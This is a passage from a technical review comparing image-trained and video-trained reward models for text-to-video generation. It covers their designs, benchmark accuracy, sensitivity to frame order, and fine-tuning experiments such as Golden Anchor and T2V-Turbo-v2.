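The ablations, which remove parts of the method one at a time, report overall scores and five broad categories, but not dynamic attribute. With text questions alone, the overall score fell below the base model's, to 52.15. Adding quality questions raised it to 53.92, and adding physics questions too raised it to the full method's 55.38. The overall score was 50.83 with two frames and did not pass the base model's until eight. Controllability, the category closest to following the prompt, hardly changed between two frames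 (27.50) and ten (27.98), although more frames should make an event easier to follow. The effect of the explanations is unclear, because the results without them are identical in every column to those for text and physics questions alone, which suggests a copying error.

Human raters compared Diffusion-DRF with the base model on 200 prompts. They preferred Diffusion-DRF's match to the text for 29% of prompts, the base model's for 17%, and neither for 54%. Excluding ties, they preferred Diffusion-DRF 63% of the time, about the same rate as for InstructVideo and VADER. The raters judged each prompt as a whole. The successes illustrated in the paper mostly involve objects and colours, such as a second dog, a missing grandchild and a pink bowl.

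### Tying questions to moments in the clip

Ma, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence*, built time into the questions. Their generator, LingBot-Video, is meant partly for robotics, where a task often has several stages. Their reward for text match first splits the caption into entities, each with its actions and the period when they should happen. It then cuts out the matching frames, with some extra time around actions and strict limits for states that should hold at a particular time. Qwen3.6-27B, a larger vision-language model, checks each item. The reward is the weighted share of checks that the clip passes:

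$$R=\frac{\sum_j w_j a_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $a_j$ is 1 if the clip passes check $j$ and 0 if it fails, and the weight $w_j$ depends on how complex the action is. Suppose the check for a candle has weight 1, and the checks for burning down and going out have weight 2 each. The faithful clip then scores 1, the clip that stays lit scores 0.6, and the still stub scores 0.2, which reverses the ranking from the first table.

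The time periods also make order easier to check. The model needs only the frames from the last second to check whether the candle has gone out by then. The reversed clip fails this check because its candle is burning in those frames, so the model doesn't have to detect the direction of time. Burning down is harder to check because it requires comparing frames within the period.

Vision-language models are still unreliable at such comparisons. They use frame order to some extent, since *Causality Matters* (2025) found that reversing the frames significantly lowered video language models' performance on questions about time. Kim and colleagues collected 1,350 questions whose correct answer changes when the clip runs backwards, but four open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave the same answer both times in 42% to 47% of cases. When comparing the speeds of two copies of a clip, ten open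 models with up to 8 billion parameters scored 32% to 39%, and chance is 33%. A reward based on such a model might miss a candle that burns down far too fast. The model that Ma, Liao and colleagues used is larger and may do better.

The reward model may already receive enough information to judge the order of events. *RESUME* (2026) examined the visual features of SigLIP and Qwen2.5-VL, the model family behind Diffusion-DRF. A measure that weighted the features by time gave a different result for 75% to 86% of clips when they ran backwards, so the features contained information about order. A better method of extracting that information could make question-based rewards more sensitive to events without a new visual encoder.

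Ma, Liao and colleagues trained LingBot-Video with six rewards, including the timed questions, but report no version trained without the questions, so their contribution hasn't been measured. The team's internal score for following prompts includes the order of actions, but combines it with objects, counting and camera movement. LingBot-Video scored highest of eight generators on the long-horizon planning tasks of RBench, a robotics benchmark, at 0.634 compared with 0.591 for the next best. Those generators differ in architecture and training data, so the lead can't be credited to the timed questions.

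A direct test would use pairs of prompts that share their objects but reverse the event, such as a candle going out and a candle being lit. Researchers could fine-tune three copies of one generator, one with an image reward, one with a video-text encoder and one with timed questions, then have people judge only whether the events happened and in what order. No experiment described here includes this comparison.

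## How do video-trained reward models differ, and do they predict human choices better?

A video reward learns from judgements of whole clips, so it could learn to score things that a single frame doesn't show. Several teams have tested image and video rewards on the same pairs of clips. The best video reward scores motion more accurately than PickScore, and video rewards tend to do well on clips like those they were trained on. On short clips from older generators, image rewards do about as well as video rewards.

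### Three designs

Most video reward models start from a vision-language model, which turns each sampled frame into tokens. Its layers combine information from all the frames, so the score can depend on how one frame differs from the next. Developers then train the model on human judgements, and the main designs differ in the questions annotators answer.

For *VideoScore*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had 20 raters, mostly graduate students, rate 33,600 clips from 11 generators on visual quality, temporal consistency, dynamic degree, match to the text, and agreement with common sense. The raters marked each aspect as bad, average or good, and a later review raised some of the best clips to a fourth level, perfect. The team added 4,000 real videos with top marks on every aspect. To turn a vision-language model into a reward model, they replaced the layer that produces words with one that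 outputs five numbers, then trained the model to minimise the squared difference between those numbers and the ratings.

The ratings were not very consistent. In a trial on 100 clips, raters gave the same score 91% of the time for dynamic degree but only 57% for how well the clip matched the text.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, relied on comparisons instead. Their model is VideoReward, also called VideoAlign after the project. Professional annotators compared 182,000 pairs of clips. The two clips in each pair came from the same prompt but different generators. Annotators chose the better clip or called a tie, separately for visual quality, motion quality and match to the text. Visual quality covered only what a paused frame can show. Motion quality covered stability between frames and physical plausibility, but under the guidelines annotators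 also marked down nearly still scenes, so this score reflects both the quality and the amount of motion.

VideoReward receives the frames first, then two special tokens that produce the visual and motion scores, then the prompt, then a token that produces the text score. Each token can use only what comes before it, so the prompt can't affect the visual or motion score. When Liu and colleagues took all three scores from one final token, changing the prompt could change a clip's visual score.

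They also extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow for ties. For clips $A$ and $B$ with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$,

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{(\theta^2-1)\,e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}{(e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B})(\theta e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})}$$

where $\theta$, set to 5, controls how common ties are. Two clips with equal scores have a 67% chance of a tie. If $A$ scores 2 points higher, the chances are 60% that it wins, 38% that the pair ties and 3% that $B$ wins. Training on a tie pulls the two scores together, whereas the ordinary Bradley-Terry model often gave tied clips very different scores.

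The same annotators had rated every clip from 1 to 5, so Liu and colleagues could compare the two kinds of data directly. A model trained on ratings picked the clip with better motion in 65.6% of pairs, excluding ties, compared with 73.5% for a model trained on comparisons. The comparison-trained model's advantage was 3.5 points for visual quality and less than one point for match to the text. Motion seems to be the hardest of the three to rate in isolation, which may put VideoScore at a disadvantage.

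The third design breaks the judgement into small questions. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionReward*, collected about 2 million yes/no answers on 33,000 clips, covering 64 questions such as whether the movement is smooth and whether the camera is stable. They trained a vision-language model to give these answers and added them up:

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{64} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[A_i=\text{yes}]$$

The weights $w_i$ come from a logistic regression on 1,795 pairs of clips for which people had stated an overall preference. Suppose smooth movement has a weight of 0.6 and refined detail 0.4. If one clip passes only the smoothness question, the other passes only the detail question, and their other answers match, the scores differ by 0.2 and the model predicts a 55% chance that people prefer the smoother clip. The weights make it easy to see what a score depends on. However, two clips with the same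 64 answers always tie, even if one is visibly better.

*VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the successor to VideoScore, does not score motion separately. It drops the score for dynamic degree because the right amount of movement depends mostly on the prompt, and it makes temporal consistency part of visual quality. The model writes out its reasons before giving scores, but after the first stage of training, a version without written reasons chose between clips more accurately, by 4 and 6 points on the two sets of pairs tested.

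| Video reward | Clips | Human judgements | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 37,600, including 4,000 real; 1 to 3 seconds | Ratings on five aspects | Five scores |
| VideoReward | 108,000; 3 to 6 seconds | 182,000 comparisons on three aspects | Three scores |
| VisionReward | 33,000, including 3,000 real | 2 million yes/no answers, 1,795 comparisons | Weighted sum |
| VideoScore2 | 27,168; 1 to 6 seconds | Ratings and comments on three aspects | Written reasons, three scores |

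### How ties affect accuracy

People often can't choose between two clips, and how researchers treat these ties changes the results a great deal. If they drop the ties, a model that guesses at random is right 50% of the time. Liu et al. and Xu et al. also report accuracy with ties included. There, the model's prediction counts as a tie when its scores for the two clips differ by less than a threshold, and the researchers choose the threshold that gives the highest accuracy.

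Random scores then reach 33.7% on GenAI-Bench, a set of 1,891 pairs that website visitors voted on, and 59.1% on the motion judgements in VideoGen-RewardBench, which Liu and colleagues built. The second figure is high because annotators called about 59% of the pairs ties, and a large enough threshold scores every pair as a tie.

VideoScore's measured accuracy depends on the evaluation method. He et al. report 78.5% on GenAI-Bench, where random scores got 37.7% under their method. Liu et al. measured VideoScore's accuracy at 71.7% without ties and 49.0% with them. It is therefore safest to compare reward models using results from the same paper.

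### Overall preference on short and longer clips

Xu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, testing three image rewards and two video rewards on the same pairs of clips from two benchmarks, GenAI-Bench and MonetBench. GenAI-Bench has clips of about two seconds, mostly from older generators. MonetBench, which they built, has 1,000 pairs of clips of up to six seconds.

| Reward | Trained on | GenAI-Bench, ties dropped | GenAI-Bench, ties included | MonetBench, ties dropped | MonetBench, ties included |
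|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Images | 72.1% | 48.4% | 58.4% | 55.8% |
| PickScore | Images | 75.4% | 52.4% | 61.6% | 57.7% |
| HPSv2 | Images | 73.0% | 49.3% | 62.5% | 59.3% |
| VideoScore | Videos | 71.4% | 47.8% | 54.9% | 49.1% |
| VisionReward | Videos | 74.4% | 51.8% | 72.1% | 64.0% |

On GenAI-Bench, all five models score within four points of each other. PickScore, an image reward, has the highest score, but about a third of the pairs are ties, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points. PickScore therefore predicted overall preference between short clips about as well as a model trained on videos.

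On MonetBench, VisionReward beats the best image reward by almost ten points when ties are excluded. Xu and colleagues conclude that longer clips contain more information about movement, which the other rewards miss. That may be part of the explanation, but VideoScore also processes several frames together, and it does worse than all three image rewards.

Training on similar clips could also explain the pattern. MonetBench's clips come from CogVideoX, VideoCrafter2 and OpenSora, the same three generators that produced VisionReward's training clips. VideoScore was trained on clips of three seconds or less. Cutting the MonetBench clips to two seconds and collecting new human choices would test the length explanation more fairly. If the image rewards then matched the video-trained rewards, length would be the likely cause.

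### Clips from newer generators

VideoGen-RewardBench is a harder test for a model trained on older clips. It has about 26,500 pairs from 12 newer generators, with clips of four to six seconds. Liu and colleagues compared accuracy on overall preference with accuracy on GenAI-Bench, leaving out ties:

| Video reward | GenAI-Bench | VideoGen-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 71.7% | 50.2% |
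| VisionReward | 72.4% | 67.6% |
| VideoReward | 72.9% | 73.6% |

VideoScore's accuracy fell to chance. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its training clips, which mostly came from older generators with obvious glitches that newer generators largely avoid. A model that learned to judge clips by severe flicker, for example, has little basis for choosing between two clips that don't flicker. VisionReward's training data included clips from somewhat newer generators, and its accuracy fell less.

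VideoReward's steady accuracy is less impressive than it looks. On GenAI-Bench, the team used only its text score because the clips differed too much from its training data in visual quality and motion. The 72.9% therefore does not measure how well VideoReward judges motion in older clips. On VideoGen-RewardBench, it has an advantage because the same team collected the training data and the benchmark labels with similar guidelines.

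Other benchmarks suggest that this advantage is large. Li and colleagues, who built IsoVRBench, also ranked nine reward models on human comparisons from VBench-2.0. VideoReward came last, matching human choices in 56.3% of pairs, excluding ties.

He et al. tested ImageReward and video reward models on VideoGen-RewardBench and on pairs they derived from T2VQA-DB, a collection of rated clips from early 2024. Both sets include ties.

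| Reward | Trained on | VideoGen-RewardBench | T2VQA-DB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Images | 47.1% | 43.5% |
| VideoScore, version 1.1 | Videos | 16.8% | 39.2% |
| VisionReward | Videos | 54.3% | 37.6% |
| VideoReward | Videos | 59.7% | 36.2% |
| VideoScore2 | Videos | 51.5% | 50.6% |

In these results from the VideoScore2 paper, VideoReward was more than 12 points ahead of ImageReward on newer clips but 7 points behind on the older collection. So a video reward can lose accuracy on clips either older or newer than its training data. ImageReward's results varied less between the two sets, although it was never the best.

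Unlike Liu and colleagues' method, this one counted two clips as tied whenever their scores differed by less than 5% of the model's range. This rule penalises models whose scores bunch together. VideoScore's 16.8% is far below the 41.9% that random scores achieved in Liu and colleagues' evaluation, and close to what a model would get by calling nearly every pair a tie. Its low score probably reflects the tie rule more than a tendency to pick the worse clip. The paper gives no result for random scores, so it is hard to say how far ImageReward's 47.1% is above chance.

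### Motion as a separate judgement

A reward model's accuracy on overall preference doesn't show how well it assesses motion. For VideoGen-RewardBench, Liu and colleagues collected separate judgements of which clip had better motion. Excluding ties, VideoReward agreed with these judgements in 74.7% of pairs, compared with 61.0% for VisionReward and 51.1% for VideoScore.

This comparison favours VideoReward because it uses a motion score only for that model. It uses VisionReward's overall sum and the mean of VideoScore's five aspects, even though both models have outputs that concern motion more directly. With ties included, VideoReward's accuracy was 66.0%, only seven points better than calling every pair a tie. VisionReward's accuracy was 59.0%, no better than that baseline.

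The benchmark didn't include image rewards, so we can't tell how much of the 74.7% requires information about time. PickScore or HPSv2 might detect some bad motion from single frames, and running them on the same motion labels would be an easy way to check.

He and colleagues provide a rough substitute test on older clips. They compared VideoScore and simpler measures against people's choices from VBench, including ties. On motion smoothness, VideoScore matched people's choices 74.0% of the time. CLIP, used to score how well each frame fits the text, matched them 47.0% of the time, and random scores 40.5%. On dynamic degree, VideoScore reached 68.0%, while a calculation of how much the pixels change between four frames reached 84.2%. VideoScore did worse partly because its figure again comes from the mean of its five aspects, only one of which concerns the amount of movement.

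The pattern is similar for individual ratings in VideoScore2's test set, which has 500 clips that people rated on visual quality, match to the text, and physical and common-sense consistency. For match to the text, ImageReward's scores correlated at 0.41 with the human ratings, higher than VideoScore 1.1's 0.31 and not far below VideoReward's 0.48. For physical consistency, which covers abrupt changes and implausible events, ImageReward's correlation was 0.23, compared with 0.47 for VideoScore 1.1. ImageReward compared better with the video-trained models on match to the text, which the objects in a single frame can often settle, than on physical consistency, which is more likely to depend on several frames.

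### Shuffled and stuttering clips

Ordinary pairs of clips differ in many ways at once, so even separate motion labels can't show which features a model uses. Li and colleagues avoided this by changing one thing about a clip and checking whether each reward scored the original higher. Each test had 1,000 pairs, chance was 50%, and ties counted as errors. If a model gave separate scores for different qualities, the researchers used the one that matched the change. PickScore's failures on reordered and held frames follow from its design, because it scores each frame separately, but the video rewards had access to several frames together.

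| Change to the clip | PickScore | VideoReward | VideoScore 1.1 | VideoScore2 | VisionReward | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six segments reordered | 45.0% | 60.8% | 54.2% | 38.2% | 27.7% | 100% |
| Frames held, so movement stutters | 54.2% | 71.6% | 34.9% | 35.9% | 31.7% | 93% |
| Movement regenerated between kept frames | 68.3% | 84.7% | 64.7% | 42.2% | 45.0% | 100% |
| One detail of the prompt changed | 78.0% | 74.1% | 60.1% | 62.1% | 66.2% | 98% |
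| 8 denoising steps instead of 50 | 68.0% | 78.5% | 70.2% | 47.6% | 80.0% | 84% |
| Weaker generator, same first frame | 75.0% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 47.0% | 54.8% | 98% |
| Weaker generator | 89.6% | 77.9% | 82.4% | 61.0% | 86.3% | 98% |
| Weakest generator | 79.4% | 64.9% | 72.9% | 49.4% | 72.6% | 100% |

VideoReward beats PickScore by about 16 points on each of the three motion tests. It scored 60.8% on reordered clips, well outside the roughly 3-point margin of error for guessing, so it uses some information about order. But it still gave the scrambled version the higher score in almost two out of five pairs, and none of the nine reward models did better.

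VisionReward tied on 21% of all pairs and VideoScore2 on 27%, so their low scores need careful interpretation. A shuffled clip contains the same frames as the original, so VisionReward may often give the same 64 answers for both. If it tied on 45% of the shuffled pairs and chose at random on the rest, it would score about 27.7%. Such a reward would be no use for keeping events in order, even though it wouldn't systematically score shuffled clips higher.

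VideoScore 1.1's result on held frames is harder to explain by ties alone, because the model would have had to tie on 30% of those pairs to be at chance on the others. It may give higher scores to the stuttering version, possibly because it learned to score consistency, which held frames raise.

Sampling too few frames may be part of the problem. VideoReward normally samples two frames per second, so a five-second clip cut into six segments has fewer than two sampled frames per segment on average. Even in the original clip, sampled frames are half a second apart, so a sudden jump may look like ordinary movement. When VideoReward was given more than four frames in total, its accuracy rose from chance (49.2%) to 66.1% on reordered clips and from 57.7% to 82.3% on held frames.

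Li and colleagues also tested two general vision-language models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B, as judges. With more frames, both improved by over 16 points on held clips but lost about 6 points on reordered ones. A model can detect a held frame by matching two identical frames, but to detect a wrong order it has to predict what should happen next. Liu and colleagues had also found that sampling at a steady rate, instead of taking a fixed number of frames, improved VideoReward's judgements of motion.

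None of the eight changes reverses or freezes the whole clip. Shuffling creates five abrupt joins, which a model could detect without knowing which way the action should run. A reversed clip has no such joins, so rewards that do badly on shuffled clips would probably do worse on reversed ones when the reversed movement looks smooth.

### Predicting the choice from the generator

PickScore did best on the three tests in which a weaker generator made the second clip. It beat VideoReward on all three and had the highest accuracy of the nine reward models on one, at 89.6%. Its average accuracy over all eight tests was 69.7%, second among the reward models to VideoReward's 73.3%. An image reward can therefore score nearly as well on average as the best video reward, yet do no better than chance when only the order of frames changes.

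The same thing can happen on ordinary benchmarks, because their pairs usually come from different generators. Li and colleagues trained a predictor that was given only the identities of the two generators, not the clips. It predicted 74.1% of people's choices on GenAI-Bench. On the same benchmark, Xu and colleagues report accuracies from 71.4% to 75.4% for the three image rewards and two video rewards. A reward could reach this accuracy just by recognising the sharper or cleaner output of a better generator, without judging anything particular to the clip.

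This limits what we can conclude from the benchmark figures about reward fine-tuning. GRPO, for instance, compares clips from a single generator, so the reward model can't rely on differences between generators, and the clips may differ mainly in motion or in whether an event takes place. VideoReward's training has the same weakness, since Liu and colleagues always paired clips from two different generators. A better benchmark for this purpose would pair clips from the same generator and record separate human choices for motion and for overall preference.

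Rankings on existing benchmarks also don't predict which models are sensitive to frame order. Across the nine reward models, the correlation between a model's rank on a published benchmark and its rank on reordered clips ranged from −0.15 to 0.37. None was statistically significant, even for TemporalBench and TempCompass, which test understanding of time in videos. With only nine models, though, a moderate relationship could easily go undetected.

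Li and colleagues then made 160,000 training pairs from their altered clips, always labelling the original as better, and used them to train a reward model from the same vision-language model as VideoReward. Without any human preference labels, it matched human choices on VBench-2.0 pairs 3.8 percentage points more often than VideoReward did. When they trained VideoReward further on the altered pairs, its accuracy rose from 56.3% to 63.5% on VBench-2.0 and from 66.4% to 69.0% on MJ-Bench-Video, another set of human judgements. What a video reward model learns therefore depends on how the clips in each training pair differ, and models seem to learn less about time from human labels on ordinary pairs than they could.

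## Does a video-trained reward produce better videos when all else is equal?

A reward that ranks finished clips well may still train a generator badly, so researchers also need to compare image and video rewards in training. Ideally, they would fine-tune two copies of the same video generator, changing only whether the reward was trained on images or videos, and then ask people which copy's clips they prefer.

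The Diffusion-DRF experiment on Wan2.1-1.3B came fairly close to holding all else equal. The video-trained VideoAlign scored higher than the image-trained PickScore on VBench-2.0, but mostly because PickScore made the generator worse than the base model. VBench-2.0 scores are automatic, so they don't show which clips people would prefer.

### The same clips with different labels

*Golden Anchor for Video Generation* keeps more things equal, although it doesn't train a video generator at all. It uses a two-stage pipeline, in which an image generator makes a picture from the prompt and an image-to-video model animates it. The researchers fine-tuned only the image generator, Z-Image-Turbo, and valued each picture by the clips it led to. For a picture $x$ and prompt $p$, the value is

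$$O(x,p)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[R(G(x,p,z))\big]$$

where $G$ is the frozen video model, $z$ is the random noise it starts from, and $R$ is a reward. Training had four stages:

1. Z-Image-Turbo made four pictures for each of 12,354 prompts, or 49,416 in total.
2. HunyuanVideo-1.5 animated each picture once. At about five minutes per clip, this took roughly 4,100 hours of graphics card time.
3. A reward scored the results. Within each prompt, the researchers paired the pictures and labelled the one with the higher score the winner, leaving out pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.05.
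4. They fine-tuned Z-Image-Turbo on these pairs with DPO.

The DPO loss here depends on how well the network denoises each picture. Let $\ell(x)$ be the network's denoising error on a picture and $\ell_{\text{ref}}(x)$ the error of the original generator. For a winner $x_w$ and loser $x_l$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[(\ell_{\text{ref}}(x_w)-\ell(x_w))-(\ell_{\text{ref}}(x_l)-\ell(x_l))\big]\Big)$$

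with $\beta=30$. Before training the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training lowers the error on the winner by 0.02 and raises it on the loser by 0.01, the loss falls to 0.34.

This method suits a comparison of rewards because it uses only which member of each pair wins. When a generator receives a reward's gradient directly, a reward with a larger scale has a larger effect, so the results reflect both what the reward favors and how large its scale is. Here the scale affects only the filter, which removed 30% of the pairs under VideoReward and 25% under HPSv3.

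The researchers tried four kinds of label. The first was a video reward, VideoReward's overall score for the clip. The second was an ordinary per-frame reward, HPSv3 averaged over the clip's frames. The third used UniPercept, a model that rates an image's aesthetics, quality, and structure and texture, on the frames. The fourth applied UniPercept and HPSv3 to the picture itself and ignored the clip. The comparison between VideoReward and per-frame HPSv3 is the best controlled, because both versions used the same pictures, clips, training settings and hardware.

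### A good picture and a good clip

Before any fine-tuning, the researchers compared UniPercept's scores for the 49,416 pictures with VideoReward's scores for the clips. The aesthetic and quality scores hardly predicted the clips' visual quality, motion quality or match to the text. No correlation exceeded 0.118 in magnitude, so none accounted for more than about 1.4% of the variation. The score for structure and texture correlated negatively with both visual and motion quality. Earlier work cited in the paper found that image-to-video models sometimes copy a very detailed picture instead of animating it, which may explain the negative correlation.

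These correlations probably understate how much a picture's quality can matter. All the pictures came from one capable generator, so few were bad, and a narrow range of quality makes any correlation smaller. The calculation also pooled all the prompts, while the training compared only pictures for the same prompt. Some subjects may make attractive pictures but dull clips, which would hide a relationship between picture quality and clip quality within each prompt.

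Fine-tuning produced a clearer difference. The table gives VideoReward's overall score for the new clips. Of the four video models, only HunyuanVideo-1.5 generated clips used in training, so the scores for the other three show whether the effect extends to models whose clips were not used.

| Source of the labels | HunyuanVideo-1.5 | LTX-Video | CogVideoX-1.5 | Kling v3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
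| No fine-tuning | −0.014 | −0.328 | −0.284 | 0.394 |
| UniPercept and HPSv3 on the picture | −0.531 | −0.763 | −0.727 | −0.862 |
| HPSv3 on the frames | −0.493 | −0.672 | −0.716 | −0.160 |
| UniPercept on the frames | −0.171 | −0.448 | −0.380 | −0.025 |
| VideoReward | 0.131 | −0.224 | −0.129 | 0.909 |

VideoReward labels raised the score on all four video models, and every kind of image label lowered it on all four. Scoring the clip's frames instead of the picture made little difference with HPSv3 on the three open models. Scoring the clip's own frames is therefore not enough to make an image reward a good predictor of VideoReward's scores.

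VideoReward both chose the winners and scored the results, which could bias the comparison towards its own labels. HPSv3 also did both, so its scores offer a partial check. On HunyuanVideo-1.5, the HPSv3 score of the frames rose from 7.00 to 7.95 with HPSv3 labels and to 7.63 with VideoReward labels. Across the four video models, VideoReward labels raised the HPSv3 score by 30% to 93% as much as HPSv3's own labels did. If each reward merely gave higher scores to the version trained on its own labels, VideoReward labels should have lowered HPSv3 scores, just as HPSv3 labels lowered VideoReward scores.

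That asymmetry favours the video reward, but it doesn't show that people would agree. The paper has no human ratings of the clips, and VideoReward came last among nine reward models when Li, He and colleagues tested them on human comparisons from VBench-2.0. The paper also gives only the overall score after fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether a version with HPSv3 labels lost points for worse motion, worse visual quality or a poorer match to the prompt.

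### Motion in the animated pictures

Dynamic degree doesn't come from either reward, and its results are much less one-sided:

| Source of the labels | HunyuanVideo-1.5 | LTX-Video | CogVideoX-1.5 | Kling v3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 82.4 | 55.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| UniPercept and HPSv3 on the picture | 79.2 | 52.8 | 75.5 | 90.0 |
| HPSv3 on the frames | 88.0 | 52.8 | 76.4 | 84.0 |
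| UniPercept on the frames | 83.8 | 59.7 | 76.4 | 82.0 |
| VideoReward | 87.0 | 63.9 | 77.3 | 94.0 |

Applying HPSv3 to frames raised dynamic degree on three of the four video models. The three open models each made 216 clips for this test, three from each of 72 pictures. On HunyuanVideo-1.5, that works out to 190 dynamic clips with HPSv3 and 188 with VideoReward. VideoReward led by two clips on CogVideoX-1.5 and by five on Kling, which made only 50. The gap was large only on LTX-Video, 138 clips to 114, and clips made from the same picture are not independent evidence.

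On CogVideoX-1.5 and Kling, all four kinds of label increased motion. Part of that increase may not come from the reward, since fine-tuning of any kind could have produced pictures that these models animate more readily. A comparison with a version fine-tuned on randomly chosen winners would have shown how large this effect is.

VideoReward looks better when coherence is also considered. With HPSv3 labels, subject consistency fell on the three video models where motion rose and increased on LTX-Video, where motion fell, which is the familiar trade-off between the two measures. With VideoReward labels, both motion and consistency rose on all four models, although the gains in consistency were below 0.6%. Motion smoothness fell with both sets of labels, but more steeply with HPSv3. On CogVideoX-1.5, it dropped from 97.2 to 94.7 with HPSv3 and to 96.3 with VideoReward. In the clips the researchers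 inspected, the edges of some fine textures, such as grass and woven fabric, shifted between frames, which might explain part of the drop.

On the paper's main metric, an average of six VBench measures, VideoReward came first on three video models and second on CogVideoX-1.5. Its lead depends on one of the six, dynamic degree. When the other five are averaged, UniPercept on frames beats VideoReward on all four models by 0.2 to 0.4 points. This isn't a clear win for UniPercept either, because its advantage comes largely from aesthetic quality, which VBench measures with another image model. But someone who cared mostly about frame quality would have little reason to prefer the video labels.

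Motion also depended on whether the researchers used an adapter in training. They attached a ready-made one to Z-Image-Turbo, a fast generator that needs only a few denoising steps, during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. When they left the adapter out and kept the VideoReward labels, HunyuanVideo-1.5's dynamic degree was 80.6 instead of 87.0, slightly below the figure without fine-tuning. The adapter therefore affected motion in that video model more than the choice between HPSv3 and VideoReward did. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the differences might be due to ordinary variation between training runs.

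### How much the picture can change

The video model stayed frozen, so the experiment can't show whether training a video generator with VideoReward would make a dog's legs move correctly, only which starting pictures each reward selects.

To measure how much the picture matters, the researchers made 12 pictures for each of 72 prompts, animated them with the same noise, and recorded whether each clip counted as dynamic. If $q$ is the share of dynamic clips, the total variance is $q(1-q)$. On LTX-Video, $q$ was 0.556, so the total was 0.247. The variance between pictures for the same prompt averaged 0.102, or 41% of the total. That share was 34% for CogVideoX-1.5 and 20% for HunyuanVideo-1.5. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which choosing a different picture can't remove.

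This may be why LTX-Video showed the largest gap between VideoReward and HPSv3. It also means that the training clips, which all came from HunyuanVideo-1.5, provided rather little information about motion. The researchers expect larger gains from a video model that responds more to its picture. However, dynamic degree is a coarse measure, so a picture may influence motion more than these figures suggest.

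### Image and video scores in T2V-Turbo

The T2V-Turbo experiments are older, but they did train the video generator itself. Their video score comes from video-text encoders, which aren't video rewards in the strict sense, but the experiments still show what happens when a score uses several frames together.

Li and colleagues found that people preferred the original T2V-Turbo's four-step clips to 50-step clips from the slower generator it imitated. Like the model's gains on objects, this result can't be credited to either of the model's two scores alone. In the version based on ModelScope, Li and colleagues also replaced the ViCLIP encoder with InternVideo2, another encoder of the same general kind. Dynamic degree, which measures motion, fell from 66.4 to 52.2, while subject consistency rose from 94.8 to 96.7 and aesthetic quality from 60.0 to 65.3.

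*T2V-Turbo-v2* isolates the effect of each reward by training the same fast generator with no reward, with each reward alone, and with every combination. CLIP and HPSv2.1 scored two random frames of each clip, while InternVideo2 scored the frames together. All versions used the same training videos and motion guidance.

| Scores used in training | Dynamic degree | Subject consistency | Motion smoothness | Aesthetic quality | Multiple objects | VBench total |
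|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 95.3 | 97.4 | 60.1 | 23.1 | 79.0 |
| HPSv2.1 | 81.4 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 63.6 | 20.8 | 79.1 |
| CLIP | 76.9 | 95.7 | 97.9 | 61.9 | 40.1 | 80.7 |
| InternVideo2 | 57.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 65.7 | 43.6 | 81.4 |
| HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 60.6 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 60.8 | 63.3 | 81.2 |
| HPSv2.1 and InternVideo2 | 58.6 | 97.2 | 97.0 | 67.7 | 47.7 | 82.0 |
| CLIP and InternVideo2 | 66.7 | 96.6 | 98.2 | 62.9 | 47.5 | 82.0 |
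| All three | 90.0 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 62.6 | 61.5 | 83.5 |

Used alone, the video-text encoder produced a higher total score than the image reward, but it lowered dynamic degree by 19 points, while the image reward raised it by five. With five clips for each of VBench's 72 prompts, that is 68 fewer dynamic clips with the video-text encoder and 18 more with the image reward. The drop is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of clips, but the increase might be.

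The extra motion under HPSv2.1 may not be an improvement. Smoothness fell by more than two points, and the flicker score fell from 97.0 to 95.2. Yuan and colleagues saw twitching shapes when they trained on equally weighted frames, and optical flow would measure twitching as motion. Human ratings of motion could settle whether the same thing happened here.

InternVideo2 raised aesthetic quality more than HPSv2.1 did, which may be because calmer clips have cleaner frames. A reward computed from several frames can improve more than motion, and here the clearest gains were in how the frames looked and whether they showed the right objects. HPSv2.1 didn't improve the multiple-objects score, but CLIP, which is also an image model, raised it by 17 points. Whether a model scores frames separately therefore explains little about whether it helps with objects.

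The effects of combining rewards don't follow from their individual effects. HPSv2.1 and CLIP each left dynamic degree at or above its starting point when used alone, but together they lowered it by 16 points. Every pair of rewards reduced motion, while all three together raised dynamic degree to 90. That last result required motion guidance, which added less than one point in a generator trained without rewards and 29 points in one trained on all three. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so some of this pattern may be due to chance.

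The scores also didn't influence training equally. In the full version, HPSv2.1 and CLIP had a weight of 0.2 and InternVideo2 had a weight of 0.5, and the models score on different scales. Lowering InternVideo2's weight might have preserved more motion, and raising HPSv2.1's might have reduced it.

### The training videos mattered more

T2V-Turbo-v2 also kept all three scores and changed the training videos, this time without motion guidance. WebVid-10M has videos of mixed quality with short captions, while OpenVid-1M and VidGen-1M have better videos and long, detailed captions.

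| Training videos | Dynamic degree without rewards | With all three | Gain in VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVid | 53.1 | 55.8 | 2.5 |
| VidGen | 78.3 | 93.6 | 2.9 |
| WebVid | 84.7 | 48.9 | 5.2 |
| OpenVid and WebVid | 61.9 | 45.3 | 7.7 |
| VidGen and WebVid | 75.6 | 61.4 | 4.4 |

Training with the same three scores lowered dynamic degree by 36 points on WebVid and raised it by 15 on VidGen. That difference is much larger than the gap between HPSv2.1 and InternVideo2 when the training videos are the same. A comparison between an image reward and a video reward may therefore come out differently with different training videos. This has already happened with HPSv2.1, which contributed most to the original T2V-Turbo, when all the training videos came from WebVid.

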